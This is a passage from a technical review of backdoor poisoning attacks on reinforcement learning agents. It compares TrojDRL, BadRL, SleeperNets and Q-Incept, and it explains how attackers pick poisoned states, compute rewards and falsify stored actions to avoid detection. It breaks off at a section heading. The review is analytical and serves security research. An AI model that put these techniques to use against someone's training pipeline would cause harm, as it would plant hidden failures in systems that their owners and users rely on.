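In Crazy Climber, the backdoored agents are hard to tell apart from the normal one by their times to failure, because the standard deviations are between 450 and 480 states. Their scores differ clearly, however. The normal agent gained an average of 13,870 points before it lost a life, and the backdoored agents gained none, presumably because they had stopped climbing. In Qbert, the scores also show a difference between the attackers that is not visible in the times. The strong attacker's agent gained 70 points before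 failing, the weak attacker's agent gained 658, and a normal agent gained 7,890.

Kiourti and colleagues concluded that an attacker can plant a backdoor without control of the actions. The evidence is good for these games, but Atari games suit the weak attacker because the agent chooses from a short list of actions. An untrained agent that picks evenly among four actions would take the target action in about 5,000 of 20,000 poisoned states. With the nine actions of Crazy Climber, it would do so in about 2,200, and with 18, the most an Atari joystick allows, in about 1,100. The strong attacker gets the target action in 10,000 states in every case. The weak attacker's number grows as the agent learns to take the target action, and poisoning starts early in training, when the agent still tries every action.

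Penalties are also more useful when the agent has only a few actions to choose from. The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so when a penalty makes the agent less likely to take one of the three wrong actions in Breakout, some of that probability passes to the target action. If the action is continuous, such as a force, the agent can avoid one wrong value by choosing another close to it, and it may almost never come near the target by chance. Kiourti and colleagues had not tested agents with continuous actions, although they thought an attack on them would probably work.

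### Attackers with more control

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argued in *BACKDOORL* that existing attacks were restricted to simple systems such as Atari games because they required changing an agent's observations at will. They turned to two-player contests, in which an opponent triggers the backdoor with a series of legal moves, so no one has to tamper with what the victim sees once the agent is in use.

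In return, the attacker needs much more control over training. As Rathbun and colleagues describe it, the attack in *BACKDOORL* takes complete control of training and teaches the agent by imitation, so the attacker can demonstrate the unwanted behaviour directly instead of waiting for the agent to try it.

*BAFFLE* (2022) lists several more attacks from these years. In one, a hostile car triggers the backdoor of a traffic-control system by accelerating or braking. In another, the trigger is a pattern spread over a series of observations. These attacks often work only if the attacker can break into the environment or manipulate the training, so they tell us little about what an outsider could do with access to only a small part of the data.

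### Choosing the states that matter

At regular intervals, many alterations fall on moments when a wrong move costs the agent little. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2023), instead altered only those states in which the target action would do the most damage. They measure this by the *attack value* of a state:

attack value = Q(best action) − Q(target action)

Suppose that the target action in Breakout is to stay still and the best action is to move right. If the ball is far away, the agent can wait a moment and still reach it, so the Q values might be 10.0 for moving right and 9.8 for staying still. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be 10.0 and 4.0. The attack value is the difference between the two, which is 0.2 in the first case and 6.0 in the second. The attacker poisons a state only if the best action there is one the attacker wants to replace and the state's attack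 value is among the highest seen so far. After training, the attacker uses the same rule to decide when to show the agent the trigger.

In its main version, BadRL also controls the actions. Like the strong attacker of 2019, it alternates between the rewarded target action and a penalised alternative. The reward is the smallest positive one that the task can give, which is less conspicuous than a fixed +1. (Ma and colleagues later tried this size of reward on the Half Cheetah robot, where it planted no backdoor.)

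Cui and colleagues altered 0.003% of the training data in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders. They describe these rates as a tenth of the 0.025% used in the 2019 attack, though 0.003% is about an eighth of it and 0.002% is about a twelfth. In a run of 80 million states, 0.003% would be 2,400 states.

The number of altered states is harder to work out. On Breakout, the attack reached a 100% success rate after 30,000 training steps. If each step were a single transition, 0.003% of them would be about one transition, so a step here presumably means a network update that uses many transitions.

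For comparison, they also ran the attack of Kiourti and colleagues, apparently at the same low rates.

| Game | Success rate, BadRL | Success rate, TrojDRL | Score lost with the trigger, BadRL | Score lost with the trigger, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 100% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Qbert | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 32.6% |

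BadRL also did this damage while showing the trigger in fewer states, 0.47% of those in Breakout compared with 1.04% for TrojDRL. TrojDRL's success rate of 26.8% in Breakout is about what an agent would get by choosing at random among four actions, so at a poisoning rate of 0.025% it had planted almost no backdoor. In Pong, TrojDRL still worked almost perfectly, which suggests that this poisoning rate was far higher than that game required.

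The success rates are measured in different states, because each rate covers only the states in which that attack shows the trigger. BadRL shows it only in the high-value states that its rule selects, so a 100% success rate does not show what the agent would do if the trigger appeared in other states.

### Which part of the attack made the difference

Besides changing how states are chosen, Cui and colleagues tuned the trigger in BadRL. They adjusted its position and colour so that learning the backdoor pushes the network in much the same direction as learning the game, which makes ordinary training less likely to erase the backdoor. To separate the effects, they tested one version without control of the actions and another with a hand-made trigger. The success rates on Breakout, and the scores without the trigger relative to a normal agent's, were as follows.

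| Version | 0.3% of the data altered | 0.03% | 0.003% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% success, 24% of normal score | 100% success, 97% of normal score | 100% success, 100% of normal score |
| No control of actions | 100% success, 53% of normal score | 82% success, 96% of normal score | 88% success, 99% of normal score |
| Hand-made trigger | 100% success, 0.2% of normal score | 93% success, 84% of normal score | 4% success, 98% of normal score |

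With the hand-made trigger, the attack still selected its states and controlled the actions, but it succeeded only 4% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.003%. The tuned trigger was therefore essential at the lowest rate, and the results do not suggest that choosing states well would have been enough. Controlling the actions had a smaller effect, raising the success rate by about 12 percentage points at 0.003%. The apparent rise in success from 82% to 88% as the poisoning rate falls is within the variation between training runs.

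At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, all three versions badly damaged the agent's normal play. This fits the failed 2019 run with one million altered states, and it gives an attacker in this game a reason to poison less data even if nobody inspects it. The result also shows that the rate an agent can tolerate depends heavily on the task and the attack, since 0.3% is below the 0.4% cap in *Angel or Demon*.

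Later researchers took up both ideas. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it changes and what values it writes there. The attack had a success rate of up to 98% against agents trained with PPO on Bipedal Walker and Hopper, two simulated walking robots with continuous actions. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) treats selecting high-value states as a rule of thumb and instead optimises the trigger and the agent's hidden behaviour together.

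Tuning a trigger is harder outside a simulator. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real-world attacker can change only some of what a robot senses. It develops printable triggers and tests them on the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

### What the attacker has to know about the task

An attacker needs good estimates of Q to calculate attack values. Cui and colleagues call their attacker "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's training algorithm, but they assume that the attacker can practise on a simulator of the clean task for as long as it takes to get these estimates. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the attacker could collect data by driving in the same area.

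Rathbun and colleagues consider this a much stronger assumption than any in the 2019 attack, and unlikely to hold if the victim trains on a private task. Their objection is weak for Atari, since anyone can run the games, but much stronger for a company's warehouse or trading system. An attacker with access to the training computer could try to learn the Q values from the victim's own transitions, though the estimates would be poor early in training.

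Cui and colleagues also prove that a suitable backdoored policy exists if triggered states never occur naturally and every targeted state has a single best action. Because the proof sets no limit on how much the attacker may alter, it shows only that such a backdoor is possible in principle. The claim that very low poisoning rates are enough depends on the experiments.

### Beyond Atari

In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues tested both attacks on agents trained with PPO in two Atari games and four other tasks. They used the weak version of TrojDRL and the version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger, and averaged the success rates over three training runs.

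| Task | Weak TrojDRL | BadRL with a hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Bitcoin trading | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car racing | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Motorway merging | 57.2% | 0.2% |

TrojDRL's weak attack, from 2019, still worked well on Atari with a different training algorithm. Its success varied on other tasks, and in car racing it also ruined the agent's normal driving. Rathbun and colleagues describe the two Atari games as highly susceptible to backdoors, so the first papers had tested their attacks on easy targets. On the merging task, a larger budget of 2.5% of states altered raised the weak attack's success rate above 90%, but the agent's return fell by 11%. BadRL's success rate on that task stayed below 40% even with 5% of states altered.

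The attack with carefully selected states did worse in all six tasks. The hand-made trigger may be part of the reason. The test may also have contributed, because Rathbun and colleagues put the trigger into every state of an episode, including many of a kind that BadRL never poisons. The selection rule may also work against an attacker who cannot force actions. It picks the states in which the target action is most harmful, and a partly trained agent has already learned to avoid harmful actions, so it would seldom choose the target action there.

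Rathbun and colleagues put much of the blame on the fixed rewards that both attacks use. They prove that such rewards can fail in some tasks however much data the attacker alters. They also say that controlling the agent's actions is unnecessary and makes an attack easier to detect.

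## 2024 to 2025: computed rewards, bounded rewards and the disputed need to change actions

In a paper posted in May 2024, Rathbun and colleagues introduced an attack called SleeperNets and argued that an attacker who sets the rewards well does not need to change the agent's actions. Later that year, the same three researchers described an attack that depends on changing actions, in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Both conclusions can be right, because the later attacker has to keep every reward within the range the task can naturally give.

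### Two tasks in which fixed rewards fail

TrojDRL, the 2019 attack, sets the reward in every triggered state to a fixed +c for the target action and −c for any other. Rathbun and colleagues built two small tasks to show that no single value of c works in every task.

In one task, the agent begins in a state called Start. The target action brings no further reward, while the other action leads to a state called Survive, which pays c at every step forever. If the trigger appears in Start, the target action has a return of c. The other action costs the agent c at first and then pays c at every later step:

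−c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 this comes to 98c, so the agent does far better by ignoring the trigger. The target action loses whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper gives 1/2, because its sum doesn't discount the first reward in Survive. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, since most agents train with a γ close to 1.)

The other task has a finish that gives a reward of c, which the agent can reach by a fast route or by a slow one that takes one more step. A normal agent takes the fast route because later rewards count for less. But if a share β of all states carries the trigger and the agent has learned to collect +c in each of them, the slow route offers one more chance of a bonus. It becomes the better choice when γ is above 1 − β. The agent then responds to the trigger as the attacker intended but does its proper task worse, so the attack is no longer stealthy.

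In both proofs the task's own rewards are as large as the attacker's, but in a given task the attacker could use a larger reward. Suppose Survive normally gives a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and 0.5% of states carry the trigger. By the same calculation, the target action yields the higher return once c exceeds about 65. But a bonus of 65 again gives the agent a reason to take the slow route. Each extra step adds about 0.3 in expected bonus, while arriving one step later at a finish worth 10 reduces the agent's return by only 0.1.

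The ruined driving in TrojDRL's car-racing runs, which used c = 10, fits this pattern. With c = 5, the return stayed at 96.2% of normal, but the attack succeeded in only 18.1% of triggered states.

### A reward that cancels the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on what the agent can expect afterwards:

reward in a triggered state = b − γV(next state)

Here b is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. To evaluate an action, the agent adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward. This addition cancels the term the attacker subtracted and leaves only b. The target action therefore has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0, even if the target action leads to a crash.

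On its own, this change would make triggered states look almost worthless, and the agent might learn to avoid the situations that lead to them. The attacker therefore also adjusts the previous step's reward, adding the state's discounted value without the trigger and subtracting its discounted value with the trigger.

CartPole shows how large these rewards can get. The target action is a push to the right. Suppose the pole is steady, either push leads to a state worth 90, and the agent still pushes left and right equally often when it sees the trigger.

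| Step | Normal reward | Computed reward | Discounted value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step before the trigger | 1 | 89.7 | 0.5 | 90.2 |
| Triggered state, push right | 1 | −88.1 | 89.1 | 1 |
| Triggered state, push left | 1 | −89.1 | 89.1 | 0 |

Without the attack, the step before the trigger would also total 90.2, so the agent's estimates for ordinary states stay the same. In the triggered state, both pushes bring a huge penalty, and the agent learns to push right only because the penalty for doing so is smaller by 1.

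The attacker doesn't know the true values, so SleeperNets estimates them after an episode ends, using the rewards that followed. Earlier attacks had to set each reward as the step happened. The practical version also uses +c and −c instead of 1 and 0, and a weight α between 0 and 1 determines how much of the future return to subtract. With α = 0, the reward in a triggered state is fixed, as in TrojDRL, but the attacker still adjusts the previous step's reward.

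### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the computed reward, assuming that the trigger never occurs naturally, that each ordinary state has exactly one triggered version, and that the attacker knows the exact values. The first is that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. The second is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An algorithm that finds the best policy will therefore take the target action when the trigger is present and perform normally when it is absent.

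The theorems describe the best policy, not what an agent learns from a limited amount of data, so they can't be used to work out how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. They hold for every poisoning rate from 0 up to, but not including, 1, even though an agent trained at a rate of 0 would never see the trigger and could not learn the backdoor.

In the motorway-merging task, the attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples. When Rathbun and colleagues set c = 40, the attack succeeded in 1.1% of triggered states at a budget of 0.1%, in 95.1% at 0.25% and in 100% at 0.5%. In later work, they trained agents on this task for 100,000 steps. If the earlier runs were equally long, the attack failed with 100 triggered states during training and worked with 250.

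Those runs had α = 0, so they did not use the reward that the theorems describe. Other runs on the same task, with α = 1 and a budget of 0.5%, come closer to testing the guarantee. In theory, any bonus above zero is enough. With c = 10 the success rate was 99.3%, but with c = 5 it averaged 33.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.7 percentage points. This is consistent with the backdoor working in one run and failing in the other two.

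The promise of normal performance has similar limits in practice. At a budget of 5%, again with α = 0, the agent's return on the merging task fell to 77.4% of normal. The standard deviation of 36.3 points suggests that at least one run had a very low return.

### Six tasks with a success rate of 100%

The main experiments used PPO agents on the six tasks where TrojDRL's weak attack had succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time on all six. The last column gives the benign return ratio, capped at 100%.

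| Task | Target action | Poisoning budget | Return relative to a normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 0.03% | 100% |
| Qbert | Move right | 0.03% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a falling price | 0.005% | 100% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Car racing | Turn right | 0.5% | 97.0% |
| Motorway merging | Merge right | 0.5% | 99.0% |

The paper's headline claim of poisoning rates below 0.05% applies to the budgets for Breakout, Qbert and Bitcoin trading, but the other three tasks had a budget ten times as large. SleeperNets pauses poisoning while the agent obeys fully, so the actual rates could be lower than the budgets, down to 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

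These are also the best results from several settings. Rathbun and colleagues tried each of the older attacks with two values of c, and SleeperNets with two values of c and three of α, so its best result was chosen from six settings rather than two. On Safety Car, all six had a success rate of 100%, but the return ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% of normal, and the table shows the highest figure. An attacker who could not test settings in advance might well have produced a noticeably worse agent.

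The best results for Safety Car and motorway merging came from runs with α = 0, so the attack did not need to subtract the future return in these tasks. Rathbun and colleagues credit its success to the attacker's view of the whole episode. Adjusting the reward on the previous step probably also helped. In car racing, the computed reward was essential. The attack succeeded in about 23% of triggered states with α = 0 and in at least 97% with α = 1.

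The triggers were easy for a network to recognise. In Safety Car, the trigger made the robot's sensors report four vases around it in a world that contains only one. In Bitcoin trading, the researchers added an input that was 1 in triggered states and 0 in all others. Such triggers satisfy the assumption that the trigger never occurs naturally, but a real attacker can seldom add an input to someone else's system. All the agents chose from a short list of actions, even in tasks such as car racing, where steering is normally continuous.

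### The case against changing actions

Rathbun and colleagues argued that changing the agent's actions is unnecessary, makes an attack easier to detect and requires more access to the victim's system. They did not test the last two claims. The older attacks in their comparison left the actions unchanged, so the results do not show how well an attacker who changed them would have done.

The point about detection is reasonable if the attacker forces the agent to carry out the target action, because the car then actually turns right and anyone who compares its movement with the policy's choice can see the difference.

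The point about access is less convincing, because SleeperNets rewrites finished episodes inside the victim's training system, where each record holds the state, action and reward together. Someone who can change the state and reward can usually change the action too. The final version of the paper acknowledges that the attacker needs direct control over the training process. It defends this assumption by citing 5,175 breaches counted in a 2024 report by the telecoms company Verizon, but that figure isn't specific to training systems.

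Other researchers doubt that an attacker would have even the access SleeperNets requires. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes access to a victim's rewards or observations as unrealistic, and Vyas, Caron and colleagues, in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, object that existing training-time attacks require the attacker to have full access. For these critics, whether the attacker also changes actions is secondary.

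### Rewards that stay within their normal range

Rathbun and colleagues named the size of the rewards as the main limitation of SleeperNets. A computed reward grows with the future return it has to cancel, and the method sets no limit on it. In CartPole, where every step gives a reward of +1, a reward of −88 would be obvious to anyone who inspected the rewards.

Their later paper measured the problem on Qbert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. SleeperNets and TrojDRL wrote rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A program that flags every reward outside the normal range would catch both attacks there with no false alarms, provided the owner knows the range. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the attacker's changes even if nobody is looking for them.

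*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, published at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, therefore adds a further stealth condition:

lowest normal reward ≤ altered reward ≤ highest normal reward

Because the attacker may not know the true limits, the experiments used the lowest and highest rewards the attacker had seen so far. The condition is stricter in some tasks than in others. In CartPole it rules out any change to the rewards, including the penalty that planted the backdoor in *UNIDOOR*.

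The condition restricts only the size of a reward. An attacker can still assign the highest possible reward in a state that never earns it, and an inspector who also compared rewards in similar states might notice. Meeting the condition is therefore necessary for an attack to stay hidden, but does not guarantee it.

### Forcing an action and falsifying the record

A small task from the paper shows the problem with bounded rewards. In the state Start, the target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to the state Prosper, which pays 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted future rewards after the other action total 99, but every reward must stay between 0 and 1.

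Suppose the trigger appears in Start. The attacker can set a reward of at most 1 for the target action and at least 0 for the other. With those rewards, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth 99, so the agent ignores the trigger. A computed reward cannot help, because cancelling the future reward would take a penalty of 99.

TrojDRL's strong attacker would force the agent to take the target action more often, but the episode would end each time. The agent would see more examples of the same bad outcome, so its estimate of the action's value would become more accurate but no higher.

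During the inception attack, the agent plays normally, choosing the other action in Start and reaching Prosper. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored state, replaces the stored action with the target action and raises the reward to 1. In the altered record, the target action appears to have led to Prosper.

| Attack on the triggered Start state | Value of the target action | Value of the other action |
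|---|---|---|
| Bounded rewards only | 1 | 99 |
| Bounded rewards and forced actions | 1 | 99 |
| Bounded rewards and falsified record | 100 | 99 |

The agent now prefers the target action whenever it sees the trigger. Once the agent is deployed, the trigger makes it actually take that action, and the episode ends.

The example can be turned into a general rule. If triggers are rare and the attacker does not falsify actions, bounded rewards can make the target action the better choice only if

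γ × (value of the state after the best action − value of the state after the target action) < highest reward − lowest reward

In Start, the left side is 99 and the right side is 1. If the agent can correct a wrong move on the next step, it may lose less than one reward, and then the attacker does not need to change any action.

Forcing and falsifying actions also leave different traces. A forced action has real consequences during training and might crash a robot. A falsified action is never carried out, so an observer watching the agent would see normal behaviour, but the stored data no longer match what happened. A victim who kept a separate log of executed actions could find the altered records by comparing the log with the stored data, and the 2024 detection argument would then also apply to this attack.

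### The guarantee for falsified records

Rathbun and colleagues prove that the inception attack can achieve both of the attacker's aims in any task while keeping rewards within bounds. In a triggered state, the target action leads to the same future as the best available action, plus a bonus if the bounds leave room for one. Other actions keep their own futures and may be penalized. The theorem on normal performance is again that the attack does not change the best policy for ordinary states.

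The proof shows that no other action can be better than the target action, but it does not rule out ties. In CartPole, the attacker cannot add a bonus or penalty. If a push to the left is best at some moment, a falsified push to the right looks exactly as good, so the agent gains nothing by choosing it over the left push.

As with SleeperNets, the guarantee applies to the best policy, not to a training run of a given length. It also requires the attacker to know which action is best in every state. The practical attack, Q-Incept, approximates this by training its own network on the agent's ordinary steps to estimate Q. It doesn't poison any data for the first 4% to 10% of training, because early estimates would be close to random. Unlike BadRL, it doesn't need a copy of the task to practise on.

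Q-Incept then favours steps in which the agent acted much better or much worse than usual. It records the good actions as the target action and gives them the highest reward, while leaving the bad actions' labels unchanged and giving them the lowest reward. In most tasks, the attack changed the action in about half of the poisoned steps. In CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network, this share rose to about 87% by the end of training.

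The extra network slows training. On the same desktop computer, Qbert ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets. An owner who knew the normal speed might notice, although the researchers expect running the two networks in parallel would reduce the delay.

### Seven tasks with bounded rewards

In the main comparison, all attacks had to keep their rewards within the observed range. TrojDRL could force actions, while SleeperNets changed only observations and rewards. The success rates are averages over five PPO training runs at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested for each task.

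| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL with forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The order of the tasks fits the rule about how much the target action harms the agent. In Breakout, the target action was to stand still, which a player can often do for several steps without harm. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt at once. On the motorway, merging right can cause a crash that ends the episode, and the reward is never negative, so the attacker cannot impose a real penalty.

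More poisoning sometimes made the older attacks less effective. On Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded in 45.9% of triggered states at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but in none at 0.3%. On Pacman, its success rate fell from 42.7% to 11.3%. A plausible reason is that the target action was a poor choice under bounded rewards, and more poisoned examples taught the agent this more reliably.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SleeperNets because it ran with α = 1, which produces large rewards that the bounds cut off. In the CartPole example, the computed rewards were −88.1 for the target action and −89.1 for the other. If the lowest permitted reward were 0, both would become 0, and the agent could not tell the two actions apart. With α = 0, the target action would have kept the highest reward and the others the lowest. TrojDRL's fixed rewards do not have this problem, so its failures on Frogger,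 CAGE-2 and motorway merging are better evidence that forced actions and bounded rewards are not enough.

When the researchers ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without changing any actions, the success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack. They concluded that the falsified actions were the most important part. The test does not show why, because falsifying an action both makes the target action look better and adds examples of it to the record. TrojDRL forced many target actions and still succeeded in only 5.6% of triggered states, which suggests that more examples alone would not have helped. A version of Q-Incept that forced the target action in the same selected states would have settled the question.

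Normal performance was mostly similar across the three attacks, except in Pacman. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the agent attacked with Q-Incept scored 457 on average, compared with 585 for SleeperNets. The standard deviation was close to 90 for both.

### How many falsified steps the attack needs

On Qbert, Q-Incept succeeded in 98.3% of triggered states at a poisoning rate of 0.03% and in 21.1% at 0.01%. The second figure is little better than the 17% expected from choosing at random among the game's six actions. Training lasted 15 million steps, so these rates correspond to 4,500 and 1,500 triggered states.

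CAGE-2 required far more poisoned steps. When 25,000 of the 5 million training steps were poisoned, the attack succeeded in about 30% of triggered states; with 50,000, it succeeded in 93.2%. The same theorem applies to both tasks, but it does not predict that CAGE-2 would need roughly ten times as many poisoned steps as the other task.

On the merging task, Q-Incept was limited mainly by poor estimates of which actions were good, because training lasted only 100,000 steps. When the researchers gave it a network already trained on the clean task, its success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. This stronger attack requires full access to the task in advance, an assumption the researchers had criticised in BadRL.

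Q-Incept also worked against agents trained with DQN on Qbert, with success rates of 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%. Records altered early in training can become outdated in DQN's replay buffer, so the researchers altered the data each time the agent sampled them. An attacker who could edit the buffer only once might do worse.

### Why changed actions came back

A low limit on poisoning does not explain why attacks went back to changing actions. On the merging task with unlimited rewards, SleeperNets succeeded in 95.1% of triggered states at a poisoning budget of 0.25%. With bounded rewards, it succeeded in only 1.5%, even though the poisoning rate was forty times higher, at 10%. On CAGE-2, neither SleeperNets nor TrojDRL succeeded in more than 6% of triggered states, even at a poisoning rate of 2%.

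The limit on the size of rewards made a difference only in tasks where the target action is very harmful to the agent. On Breakout, SleeperNets still reached 100% attack success with bounded rewards at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, without changing any actions. In Frogger or the motorway task, one reward within the normal range cannot make up for a lost game or a crash, so the attacker has to make the target action appear to lead to a better outcome than it does.

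## Why a rarely taken target action is hard to teach

Even an attacker who can set rewards of any size needs training records in which the agent takes the target action. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues attribute failed attacks on agents with continuous actions to "low-frequency target actions". Their evidence is indirect, because they compare attacks that supply the target actions with attacks that don't, but do not count how often agents took those actions on their own.

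### Counting the rewarded examples

A reward can reinforce only an action that appears in the training record, because PPO adjusts the probabilities of recorded actions and DQN corrects their Q values. A network generalises a little, so rewarding a force of 0.93 also makes 0.94 more likely, but this doesn't help the attacker if all the agent's actions are far from the ones the attacker would reward.

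If the attacker leaves the actions alone, the expected number of rewarded examples, or hits, is

expected hits = training transitions × poisoning rate × target-action frequency

The *target-action frequency* is the share of poisoned states in which the agent itself chooses the target action during training. *Angel or Demon* caps the poisoning rate at 0.4%, which allows 4,000 poisoned transitions out of one million. An agent that chooses evenly among four discrete actions would take the target action in about 1,000 of those.

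For continuous actions, suppose that an invented agent spreads its actions evenly between −1 and 1 in each of d dimensions, for example one dimension per motor. An action counts as a hit if its Euclidean distance from the target is at most ε. The target lies in the interior of the range, at least ε from every limit. The hits then fill a ball around the target (an interval in one dimension, a disc in two), and the frequency is the volume of this ball divided by the volume of the whole range:

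target-action frequency = π^(d/2) × ε^d ÷ (Γ(d/2 + 1) × 2^d)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In three dimensions with ε = 0.05, the ball has a volume of 4/3 × π × 0.05³, or about 0.00052, and the range has a volume of 8, so about one action in 15,300 is a hit. The following table is illustrative and based on these assumptions, not on measurements.

| Action space | Target-action frequency | Expected hits in 4,000 poisoned transitions | Chance of no hit at all |
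|---|---|---|---|
| Four discrete actions | 25% | 1,000 | practically zero |
| One continuous dimension | 5% | 200 | practically zero |
| Two dimensions | 0.2% | 8 | 0.04% |
| Three dimensions | 0.0065% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Six dimensions | 0.00000013% | 0.000005 | over 99.999% |

Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has six motors, and each action sets all six. If the agent takes the target action about once in 200 billion steps, an attacker would need about 200,000 training runs of a million steps each to expect to see it once.

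There is no general rule for how many hits an attack needs. In the motorway-merging task, SleeperNets probably succeeded with about 250 triggered states, so a few hundred hits can be enough when actions are discrete. By that standard, an attack looks feasible in the table's one-dimensional case and infeasible in the six-dimensional one.

### How real agents differ from the calculation

Real agents take some actions more often than others. A target action that is also useful for the proper task can be very common, like the push to the right in CartPole, while a useless one may be much rarer than in the table.

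Extreme actions can be common for a technical reason. Many continuous policies draw each action from a bell curve, and the training program then clips anything outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a common starting value, about 16% of draws exceed +1 and become exactly +1. If the target is +1 in every dimension, the 4,000 poisoned transitions would contain about 16 such actions in three dimensions and 0.06 in six. With evenly spread actions, the same target would get only 0.03 hits in three dimensions, because seven-eighths of the ball would lie outside the range. (The benefit depends on the program storing the clipped action. If it stores the original draw, a value of 1.7 would count as a miss.)

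Nearly all the continuous target actions in *UNIDOOR* are extremes, such as a torque of 1 on every motor. The table's figures for interior targets therefore overstate the difficulty of most of those experiments. Even with clipping, though, the attacker gets practically no examples of the target action when actions have six dimensions.

Interior targets are also harder to learn for a reason unrelated to rarity. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-control models that learn by imitating recorded actions. They trained these models directly on the target action, so examples were not scarce. On three simulated robots, the attack succeeded in 99.3% to 100% of trials when every component of the target was 1 or −1. When every component was 0, the rates were 51.3%, 77.7% and 11.0%. This is likely because a network can overshoot an extreme target and still end up at the limit,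 but must reproduce an interior one accurately. If an attack on a reinforcement learning agent fails with an interior target, the rarity of the target action may be only part of the cause.

Dai and colleagues also define a hit differently, by requiring each component of the action to be within ε of its target. The hits then fill a cube instead of a ball, and their frequency for evenly spread actions is ε^d. In six dimensions with ε = 0.05, this gives about 12 times as many hits as the Euclidean rule, but the expected number is still only 0.00006.

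*Fox in the Henhouse* reports that its attack worked as well with continuous actions as with discrete ones, in a two-player pushing game where each action has five components between 0 and 1. This seems to contradict the effect of dimension, but whether it does depends on the tolerance. If the agent spread its actions evenly and each component had to be within 0.05 of an interior target, one action in 100,000 would match. With a tolerance of 0.25, about one in 32 would. An attack can therefore succeed easily in five dimensions if it accepts a wide enough range of actions.

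### Why hits can become rarer during training

How often the agent takes the target action also changes as it learns. Until the network learns to treat the trigger as important, the agent will usually act in a triggered state much as it would in a similar state without the trigger. Attackers often choose a harmful action as the target, and the agent takes fewer harmful actions as it gets better at its proper task.

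Two papers on reward poisoning assume this tendency in their theory. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an efficient learning algorithm mostly takes optimal or nearly optimal actions during training. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar assumption and explains that such an algorithm has to explore poor actions less often. These assumptions are reasonable for good learners, but they don't measure how often an agent takes a given target action.

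Hits can become rare very quickly as a policy becomes less random. Suppose the best force in some state is 0, the target is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. The agent draws its force from a bell curve centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 4,000 poisoned transitions would contain about 194 hits on average. With 0.2 there would be 37, and with 0.1 only 0.01. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the number of hits by a factor of more than 10,000, because the target is then five standard deviations from the mean instead of one.

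*Angel or Demon* provides some indirect evidence. In its two multi-agent tasks, normally trained agents had an ASR of 0.000. Since this is rounded to three decimals, they chose the target action less than once in 2,000 actions. At that rate, 4,000 poisoned transitions would contain fewer than two target actions. However, this ASR was measured after training, and the agents would have explored more during training.

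In one of these tasks, a pursuit game, an attack on agents trained with the multi-agent algorithm MADDPG had an ASR of 65.4% when it began at the start of training and 0.0% when it began after training. Reduced exploration may have contributed to this failure but cannot fully explain it, because the attack itself wrote the target action into some of the records. Ma and colleagues generally attribute the difficulty of attacking trained agents to a loss of plasticity, which is a network's ability to keep learning.

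*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* lists the agents' fast learning as one reason the motorway-merging task was hard to attack. An agent that learns fast would soon stop merging to the right at bad moments. But TrojDRL failed on this task even though it forced the target action, so rarity was not the only obstacle.

The target action can also become more frequent during training, because an agent that has begun to link it with the trigger chooses it more often when the trigger appears. Early training therefore matters most to an attacker who cannot supply the action. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues nevertheless recommend delaying the poisoning briefly, until the agent has completed ten episodes or its normalised performance has reached 0.05, because the backdoor is simpler than the proper task and could otherwise dominate early learning.

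### What a higher rate, a looser tolerance or a larger reward can do

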